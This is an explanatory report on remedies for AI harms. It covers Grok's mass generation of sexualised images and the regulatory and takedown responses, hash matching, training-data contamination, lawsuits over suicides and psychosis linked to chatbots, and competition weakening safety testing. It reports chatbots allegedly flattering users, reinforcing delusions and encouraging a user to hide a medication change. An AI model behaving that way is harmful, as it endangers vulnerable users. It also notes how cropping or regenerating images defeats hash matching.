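| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted sorting of 20,000 random images | About 3 million images of men, women or children (65%) |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Analysis of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok | 53% showed people in "minimal attire" |

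CCDH drew its sample from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly in those 11 days, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). It classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to the total, which gave an estimate of 3,002,712 (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The sampling error is about 30,000 images either way.

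CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters much more. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that CCDH counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as sexual poses. CCDH also didn't examine the original photographs or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the people shown had no objection. Musk, for example, reposted a picture of himself in a bikini. The three million figure is therefore not a count of victims, but even a tenth of it would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

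The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Scaling up from these gives about 23,000 images, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. Gilmour (2026) reports in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* that X limited Grok's image tool to paying users on 9 January and announced a block on editing pictures of real people on 14 January. The first limit was weak because paying users could still make sexualised images. At the average of 273,000 sexualised images a day estimated by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a complete block on 5 January would have prevented about 1.1 million of the three million images.

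Neither step removed the existing images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still on X. CCDH also found that after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct web address could still open the image. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on xAI's Grok platform.

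### What regulators did about Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about the chatbot until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January and had reached no provisional finding nine months later, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. An investigation this slow may deter other companies, but it is far too late to limit the spread of January's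 images.

Britain's Online Safety Act also leaves gaps. It covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornographic material, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Grok's posts fell under the Act because they appeared on a social network, but an image made in a private chat with another chatbot might not be covered.

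The European Union has gone further and banned certain AI tools outright. From 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU to make intimate images of people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The European Union's regulation applies to a provider in two situations:

- It intends the system to make such material.
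- Such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A general image generator like Grok's would fall under the second of these. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. If users get around them, the provider must take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system. That qualification matters for open-weight image models because people can run them offline, where no provider can correct them.

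The ban covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover a realistic picture that puts someone in an ordinary bikini, so many of the images that CCDH counted in January would not have violated it, although other laws might still apply. The ban also applies to making images, so it gives victims no new way to get existing ones removed.

A broader ban can instead cover too much. In July, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026) thinks society should shun such apps and the use of Grok to put people in bathing suits, but he argues in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the law is badly drafted, far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

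Blocking one chatbot also leaves its competitors running. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem on X goes much further than Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it.

### Taking down the original

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of (FTC, 2026).

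A removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is valid if it is signed, helps the platform find the image, states in good faith that the person shown did not consent, and includes contact details. The person shown, or someone acting for them, can send it. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* explains that the duty to remove images applies to sites and apps that mainly carry users' content, and to services that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images. It doesn't apply to email or broadband providers. A platform that fails to comply risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

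The Act protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. A platform that doubts a removal request therefore has a strong incentive to grant it anyway. This helps victims, but it also makes it easier to suppress a genuine news photograph with a false claim.

A 48-hour removal deadline is short for a legal process, but a popular post can get most of its views in that time. Suppose an image gets 10,000 views on its first day and half as many on each day after that, for about 20,000 in all. If the victim reports it at the end of the second day and the platform takes the full 48 hours, it will have about 18,750 views by the time it is removed. Instant removal would have cut that only to 15,000, so most of the harm in this example happens before the victim reports the image.

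The FTC, which enforces the platform rules, wrote to 15 large companies, including X, before the deadline (FTC, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites on 20 May. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain if 48 hours had passed without a removal or a reply. These steps show that the agency is paying attention, but letters are weak evidence that platforms are complying. A count of requests, removals and missed deadlines would be useful evidence, but neither the FTC nor the platforms seem to have published one.

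Victims still have to do much of the work of getting images removed, and they can't request the removal of an image they don't know about. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes a campaigner who says traumatised people are "expected to find images of themselves" and then have to wait through a long investigation. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) reports that many victims fear an image will resurface after a site has removed it.

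### Finding copies by hash matching

Hash matching lets a site recognise a known image without a person looking at every upload. Software turns the image into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. Image matching needs a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. Anthropic's ledger of software flaws uses a different kind of hash, which changes completely if one character changes.

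One simple method works like this:

1. Shrink the image to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. Compare each square with the one to its right. Write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if it isn't.
3. Join the results from all eight rows into a string of 64 digits.
4. Count how many digits differ between this string and the string for a known image. If only a few do, treat the two pictures as a match.

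Saving a picture at a smaller size might change two or three of the 64 digits, while two unrelated pictures typically differ in about 32. A site that allows up to five differences will miss some altered copies. If it allows 15, it will catch more of them but also flag more unrelated pictures. On a site that receives 100 million uploads a day, one false match per million means 100 false matches a day. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* therefore asks for more human checking when a company sets its system to catch as many copies as possible.

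StopNCII, a database run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people make the hash on their own phone or computer. The site receives only the hash, so the victim doesn't have to send the picture to strangers (Ofcom, 2026). This can work even before anyone has posted the image, as long as the victim has a copy.

Hash matching is good at stopping someone from uploading the same file again, but it fails in several common situations:

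- Cropping, mirroring or covering part of the picture can change too many digits. Better systems cope with some of these changes, but a determined user can keep editing until the upload succeeds.
- In an end-to-end encrypted chat, the company can't see the picture. It would have to check on the user's own device, which many privacy advocates oppose.
- A site that profits from such images has no reason to join the scheme.
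- A user can ask an image generator for another picture of the same person. The new picture has a different hash, and nobody has reported it yet.

The last gap is the hardest to close because victims take much longer to find a new image than the seconds it takes to generate one. Hashing worked better when abusers had to reuse a small number of real photographs.

Britain now asks platforms for broader image matching than the United States does. The American duty covers "known identical copies", so a user may be able to avoid it by cropping a picture slightly, although the FTC has also asked platforms to consider hashing removed images and sharing the hashes. Ofcom expects services at risk to match similar pictures too, or to prove that another method works equally well, and its deadline was 30 September 2026. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* identifies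 adult sites and instant messaging as particularly high-risk, and Ofcom is investigating two adult services. It also plans to consult by the end of the year on how to apply a new 48-hour removal rule.

### Removing search results

If a site refuses to delete an image, a search engine can still stop showing it to people who search for the victim's name. This is often the most useful step against an uncooperative site, because an employer or a new acquaintance is much more likely to search for a name than to visit an obscure forum. Google lets people request the removal of fake explicit images of themselves, and when it grants a request, it also tries to filter out duplicates and similar results.

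Microsoft has combined this with hash matching. In September 2024, it said it had used StopNCII's hashes to act on 268,899 images in Bing's image search. That is good evidence that the method finds real copies on a large scale, but nobody can calculate its success rate without knowing how many copies it missed.

After a search engine removes a page from its results, the page stays online, and people can still reach it through a link or another search engine. The victim may also have to send a new request each time the site changes its address.

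### Correcting false information

A correction does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes. Most people who saw the ones Grok generated knew they were fake, but the images still humiliated their targets. Corrections are more useful when the harm depends on people believing something false.

In May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter (now X). The local fire department soon said there had been no explosion. American share prices dipped slightly and recovered within minutes, but anyone who sold shares during the dip kept the loss.

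People can also keep using a claim after accepting that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert demonstrated it in 1994 by having people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still drew on the paint and gas when explaining, for instance, why there was so much smoke. Fewer did so when the correction came with evidence of another cause, such as arson. Without an alternative, readers seem to have kept the false explanation because it filled a gap in the story.

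On average, a falsehood has a small effect on people's judgements after it has been corrected. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 between exposure to a corrected falsehood and later judgements. Roughly, this means that someone who read a falsehood and its correction would lean further towards the falsehood than someone who read neither about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if corrections worked perfectly. The result was only just statistically significant.

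The studies tested only people who had been shown the correction, so their results don't cover people who never see it. If a million people see a fake news report and 100,000 of them see the correction, the 900,000 who saw only the report are a much bigger problem than the lingering effect on those who saw both. Getting the correction to the people who saw the report therefore probably matters more than perfecting its wording.

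Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they are coherent, fit the audience's view of the world and come from the source of the original claim. They work less well after a delay, after people have heard the claim several times, or when people trusted its source. This supports a quick notice from the developer in the same conversation where a chatbot gave the false answer. The notice should include the right answer, since a bare retraction leaves a gap in the user's understanding.

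### What later models learn from it

Developers collect much of their training data with programs that copy web pages in bulk. If a site deletes a false article after a program has copied it, the article is still in the collection. Developers filter these collections, but a well-written false article looks much like any other text. Deleting the article from the data doesn't change the weights of a model that has already trained on it.

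LAION-5B was a public list of more than 5 billion links to images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse on the list, many of them found by hash matching. Outside experts confirmed over 1,000. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but developers had already trained models on the old list, and people had downloaded those models. AI-generated images can enter a dataset in the same way.

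Some researchers also fear model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the last. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model of 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and after several rounds the model wrote nonsense. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

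Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then asked what happens if developers add generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they could calculate the answer. If e is the error after training once on real data, the error after n rounds is:

- with replacement: n × e
- with accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement and about 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many rounds follow. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with small language and image models. The web is closer to accumulation, because old pages mostly remain when new ones appear.

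That makes total collapse unlikely as long as developers keep their older data, but generated data can still do harm. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues later showed, also in a simple mathematical model, that even a small fixed share of poor generated data can stop a larger training set from improving the result. The quality of the generated data matters, since companies that distil competitors' models deliberately choose generated answers to train on and get better models from them.

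These experiments measure average quality, so they can't show whether a particular lie about someone will pass from one model to the next. A lie that many sites have copied is probably more likely to be passed on than one that appeared on a single page for a day, which is another reason to remove copies early. If a later model repeats the lie, the developer can usually block that answer with a filter, but would have to do so for every model that learned it.

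## Deaths and psychological injuries linked to chatbots

Someone harmed by a fake image can at least ask websites to delete it. When a person dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the restorable share is 0, and the developer can only try to prevent another death. To do that, it needs to know whether the chatbot contributed and how. (Anyone who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.)

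Arguments about these deaths often mix up three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A death followed chatbot use | A death record and dated account records | With so many users, some will die soon after a chat by coincidence |
| The chatbot contributed | The full chat history, the person's medical and personal history, and a reason to think things would have gone differently without the chats | Each side can quote the excerpts that suit it |
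| An earlier safeguard would have prevented the death | Signs that the safeguard would have triggered in those chats and changed what the person or somebody nearby did | A safeguard can improve most answers and still fail in one conversation |

A death that follows chatbot use is weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused it. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. In October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, roughly a tenth of the world's population. At the average rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. But if ChatGPT raised that number by 1 per cent, it would cause about 700 more deaths a year, and national statistics would probably not reveal them.

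### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. He had been using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had since rehired the founders. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into sexualised conversations and prompted him to kill himself.

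Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. The judge rejected that argument in 2025 and let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes a narrower ruling, in which the judge was "not prepared" to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and treated the app as a product because the claims concerned its design. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The parties settled before a trial could test whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

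Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025 (Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August, his parents allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They say OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but didn't end them, because the company put engagement before safety (Fortune (2025)).

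OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts had begun several years before he first used it.

Those facts, if correct, don't settle whether ChatGPT contributed, because a bad answer may do the most harm to someone already at risk. The referrals suggest that ChatGPT often detected the danger, but also that the conversations continued after many warning signs. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that safeguards can break down in long conversations and that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. This makes the parents' account more plausible, but it doesn't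 show what happened in their son's case.

Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that it rolled back later that month, so the update can't explain his death.

### The later suits

In February 2026 a California judge agreed to group 12 suits against OpenAI, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The first eight suits, including the Raines', concern five people who died and three who survived. In their petition, lawyers for most of these plaintiffs say all eight people used GPT-4o and came to harm in or after April 2025. They blame features that they say made users dependent, such as a memory for intimate details, a humanlike manner and a tendency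 to agree. The similarities may point to a design fault, but they may also reflect which clients the lawyers chose to represent and which facts they chose to stress.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause his estate's case because hers was already before a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether the model caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his suicide. A court may have to decide the cause of each death separately, even when both followed the same chats.

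Not all of the deaths are suicides. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned the reduction without a doctor, encouraged her to hide it and dismissed her symptoms. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and a test found little of the medicine in her body. Those findings fit the parents' account but don't show why she reduced her medication, so the chat history is the most important evidence. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care.

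The largest group of suits concerns people who may never have used ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but hadn't told the police. Survivors, victims' families, the provincial government and the school district have filed 41 suits. The plaintiffs say two employees thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the authorities. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that the case fell below its threshold for a referral. The company also argues that it had no duty to warn, that free speech covers the conversations and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. It says none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

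Nine US states have also sued OpenAI: Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. A state may therefore be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled its customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

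The rulings so far let cases proceed or decide where courts will hear them. None finds that a chatbot caused a death.

### When each fix arrived

| Case | Date of death | Related measure | Date of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III | February 2024 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025, 21 months after |
| Adam Raine | April 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | September 2025, over five months after |
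| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | August 2025 | OpenAI retrains its default model to respond better to delusions and distress | 3 October 2025, about two months after |
| Tumbler Ridge victims | 10 February 2026 | OpenAI closes the attacker's first account | June 2025, about eight months before |
| Bowen Wan | About 12 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026, one day after |
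| Mathias Habib | 22 April 2026 | Parental controls and the retrained default model | September and October 2025, over six months before |

A fix introduced after a death might not have prevented it. Parental controls, for instance, help only if a parent sets them up and the teenager keeps using the linked account.

If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o on 29 January, the day it announced the model's retirement, Wan couldn't have consulted it in the last two weeks of her life. She had started asking about her medicine earlier in January and could have asked another model. But switching might have helped if OpenAI is right that its newer models handle emergencies better.

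Mathias Habib died after OpenAI had already made its main repairs. He was 15, lived in Lebanon and had no history of mental illness, according to his family. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents say that his conversations with ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy moved towards nihilism over three months, that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. They also say that police identified the conversations as a contributing factor. If the chat records confirm their account, the question for OpenAI is why its safeguards didn't alert an adult during those 23 days.

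Closing the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account didn't end the attacker's use of ChatGPT, because a ban stops only one account. A call to the police might have led to a visit, but the chat records alone can't show whether a visit would have prevented the killings. That depends on what the police could have found and lawfully done.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI published the first large estimates in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users cited in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

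This is a count of people in distress, and it doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been suicidal without it, and some may have got useful help from it. The weekly figures can't be added up over a year because the same person may appear in many weeks.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

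All of these numbers are uncertain because the conversations are rare. Suppose 5 in 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds four of them but wrongly flags three other people. It would report 7 in 10,000, the same as OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change its figures substantially.

### Evidence that chatbots cause harm

In 2025, in the largest controlled study of ordinary chatbot use, Cathy Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

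But the participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may talk to one more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. It is therefore better evidence that heavy use and loneliness are linked than that heavy use causes loneliness. A trial that paid half of a group of heavy users to cut down would test causation directly, but it would need a very large number of people to detect an effect on something as rare as psychosis or suicide.

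In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old patient who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her that she wasn't crazy. She had no history of psychosis, but she had gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to it. The chat logs make it plausible that the chatbot reinforced her delusion, but no one can tell from a single case whether she would have become ill anyway.

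The Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and colleagues looked for such cases more systematically by searching the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 38 whom chatbot use may have harmed, most often by making delusions worse. The true number could be much higher, because the search found only cases in which a clinician had written about the chatbot. The notes also described patients who used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

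Together, this is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can worsen a vulnerable person's delusion. The evidence that chatbots often cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker, and nobody has a sound estimate of how many deaths chatbots contribute to.

### Who recovers

A delusion that lifts after treatment is a much smaller loss than a death, but the person can still lose a job, savings or a marriage. The patient in Pierre's report recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medicine. Three months later she had stopped taking it, restarted the stimulant and gone back to long chatbot sessions, and she needed another short hospital stay.

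Some people recover without going to hospital. Allan Brooks, one of the three living plaintiffs in the first group of suits, spent about three weeks in 2025 convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. The New York Times reported that he began to doubt the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini and received the reply that it was almost certainly false. A second opinion may help less when someone's delusion already includes the people or tools that would give it.

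Bad medical advice can also cause a treatable injury. In 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital paranoid and hallucinating, because bromide is toxic in that quantity. He recovered after three weeks of treatment.

Longer-term outcomes are mostly unknown. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes two more living plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt. Complaints like these cover events only up to the filing and usually give one side's account. Published case reports may also make recovery look more common than it is,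 since doctors lose track of patients who don't return. A register that followed such patients for several years would show far more reliably how many injuries last.

### Safeguards and their measured effects

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to slower reasoning models, which it says follow its safety rules more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes this as part of a 120-day plan. OpenAI then retrained its default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians and released the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

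| OpenAI's measure | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers in hard tests, August version of GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers in hard tests, October version | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in substandard answers in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

OpenAI chose test conversations that its models tended to handle badly, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use. Clinicians counted 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of ratings.

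These are large improvements in what the model writes, but nobody has shown how far they reduce injuries or deaths. OpenAI also published how much the rate of substandard answers fell in real use, but not the rate itself. If 1 per cent of the 1.2 million people had received such an answer each week, a 65 per cent cut would still leave 4,200 a week.

Long conversations remain the hardest case because each message may look harmless on its own. OpenAI estimated that its latest models at the time stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. It has since added safety summaries, which carry forward signs of risk from earlier exchanges. In its tests, users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so OpenAI may have added some protection without making answers much worse for other users.

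The measures for minors have less evidence behind them. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use it, and receive an alert if OpenAI sees signs of acute distress. In January 2026, the company began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applying stricter rules to those it thinks are under 18. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for minors. Neither company seems to have published data on whether these steps reduce self-harm. Some teenagers will lie about their age or move to an app with fewer limits.

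A company could have people review every conversation with signs of suicidal planning. At five minutes for each of 1.2 million users, this would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff, which OpenAI could afford. Deciding whom to tell is harder, because most alerts would concern people who were not about to act. An unexpected police visit can frighten someone in distress, and alerting an abusive parent can endanger a teenager. Families and reviewers would both need a threshold that accounts for these harms as well as missed warnings.

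It is also unclear when a chatbot should end a conversation. In their complaint, the Raines criticise OpenAI for not ending the conversations. Ending one removes the risk that the chatbot will give a worse answer, but may leave a suicidal person alone. Handing the conversation to a trained person would be better than continuing or ending it, if someone is available and the user agrees.

### When a chatbot helps, and when it disappears

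Some people get better with help from a chatbot. In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built for therapy, with 210 adults. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among participants with depression who used it, a clearly larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. The trial is good evidence for Therabot but weaker evidence for ChatGPT, because clinical experts helped write Therabot's training conversations and staff monitored its messages for signs of danger.

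Evidence about companion apps is more anecdotal. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used Replika said, unprompted, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may be right, but the study had no comparison group and couldn't include anyone who had died.

If chatbots prevent some deaths and contribute to others, switching them off for everyone in distress could also do harm. Users who depend on a chatbot may suffer when it changes, as some GPT-4o users did. When Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, many users described grief, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted suicide-prevention contacts. Character.AI reduced this risk somewhat before it banned minors from open-ended chat, by limiting them to two hours a day and lowering the limit over several weeks. A developer that has to remove a dangerous model at once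 can't phase it out this way, but it can tell users in advance where to find human help and keep a safer model available.

### What settlements can repair

Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia in January 2026 and settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The terms are confidential, and the settlement isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to the consumer site OpenClassActions (*Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*).

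Money can cover a funeral, a parent's lost earnings or counselling for siblings, but it restores nothing to the person who died. If damages pay for treatment that ends a survivor's delusion, the survivor recovers part of what they lost, though missed years of work or a broken relationship may remain. Early payment may matter more to a survivor than a larger sum years later.

A confidential settlement also leaves the question of cause open. It spares a family the strain of a trial, but it doesn't show other families what the company knew or let researchers study the conversations. A public judgment could establish those facts and sometimes require changes to the product. The Habib family is asking for damages and for limits on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe.

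Access to the chat records is already in dispute in the Tumbler Ridge litigation. OpenAI wants the attacker's full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that disclosure could harm the Canadian police investigation. The provincial government and the school district say sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages, and propose removing only the sensitive parts. On 17 December 2026, a judge was due to hear a request from Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, to open the records.

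## Reversing changes in competition and safety norms

A court can order a company to change its chatbot. It can do much less if a whole industry has become less careful, because no single company decided on that change or can reverse it.

Safety norms are the precautions developers expect of themselves and each other, such as testing a model for a minimum time before release or keeping certain abilities from the public. Some companies write their norms down, but many norms are only habits, which can weaken without any announcement.

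### How competition lowers a standard

Suppose three companies that normally test for eight weeks are building agents that read a customer's email and pay bills. Company A releases its agent after two weeks. Customers like it, rebuild their office routines around it and start asking the other companies why they have nothing similar. Company B has six weeks of tests left, but it is losing contracts, so it cuts the tests short. Company C then compares its agent with the two already on sale, finds that it adds little danger and releases it as well, and two weeks becomes the normal length of a test.

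Competition makes this process hard to reverse. If Company A withdraws its agent for six weeks of tests, its customers move to Company B, so Company A loses money and the customers are no safer.

In principle, all three companies could return to eight weeks tomorrow, so the norm is easier to restore than a deleted database without a backup. But the restored norm would apply only to new releases. If one of them had published its agent's weights in the meantime, people would keep running the copies.

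### A game with two firms

A simple game shows why a firm that regrets cutting its tests may still not restore them. Two firms each choose whether to test fully or cut their tests. The numbers are invented and stand for how well each firm does.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests fully | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Firm A cuts testing | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

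Firm A does one point better by cutting its tests, whatever Firm B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B has cut. The same is true for B, so both cut and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they had before. If A alone then restores its tests, it drops from 2 to 1. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers cover only the firms' own interests and exclude any harm to the public.

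One assumption behind this result, which may not hold, is that customers reward speed more than they punish faults. If banks and hospitals refused to buy a poorly tested model, a firm that cut its tests alone might get only 2.5, less than the 3 it gets when both test, so neither firm would want to cut first. Once both had cut, a firm that restored its tests alone would still drop to 1. But if both restored them together, each would have a reason to keep testing, so a public promise might be enough to bring the tests back.

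The game also assumes that the firms choose only once. Real developers release several models a year, and a firm that cuts its tests now can expect its rival to do so next time. Let w be how much the firm values the next release compared with this one. Cutting gains it 1 point now and costs it 1 point in every later round, for a total cost of

w + w² + w³ + … = w / (1 − w)

The firm does better by continuing to test if this loss is more than 1, which requires w to be above 0.5. If the rival takes two rounds to notice that the firm has stopped testing, the firm gains 1 + w before the losses begin, so w has to be above about 0.71. Firms that can check on each other quickly therefore need less patience to keep an agreement.

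A binding rule changes the payoffs directly. If the expected fine for cutting tests is more than 1 point, a firm does better by testing even when its rival has already cut its tests. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine itself has to be more than 4 points.

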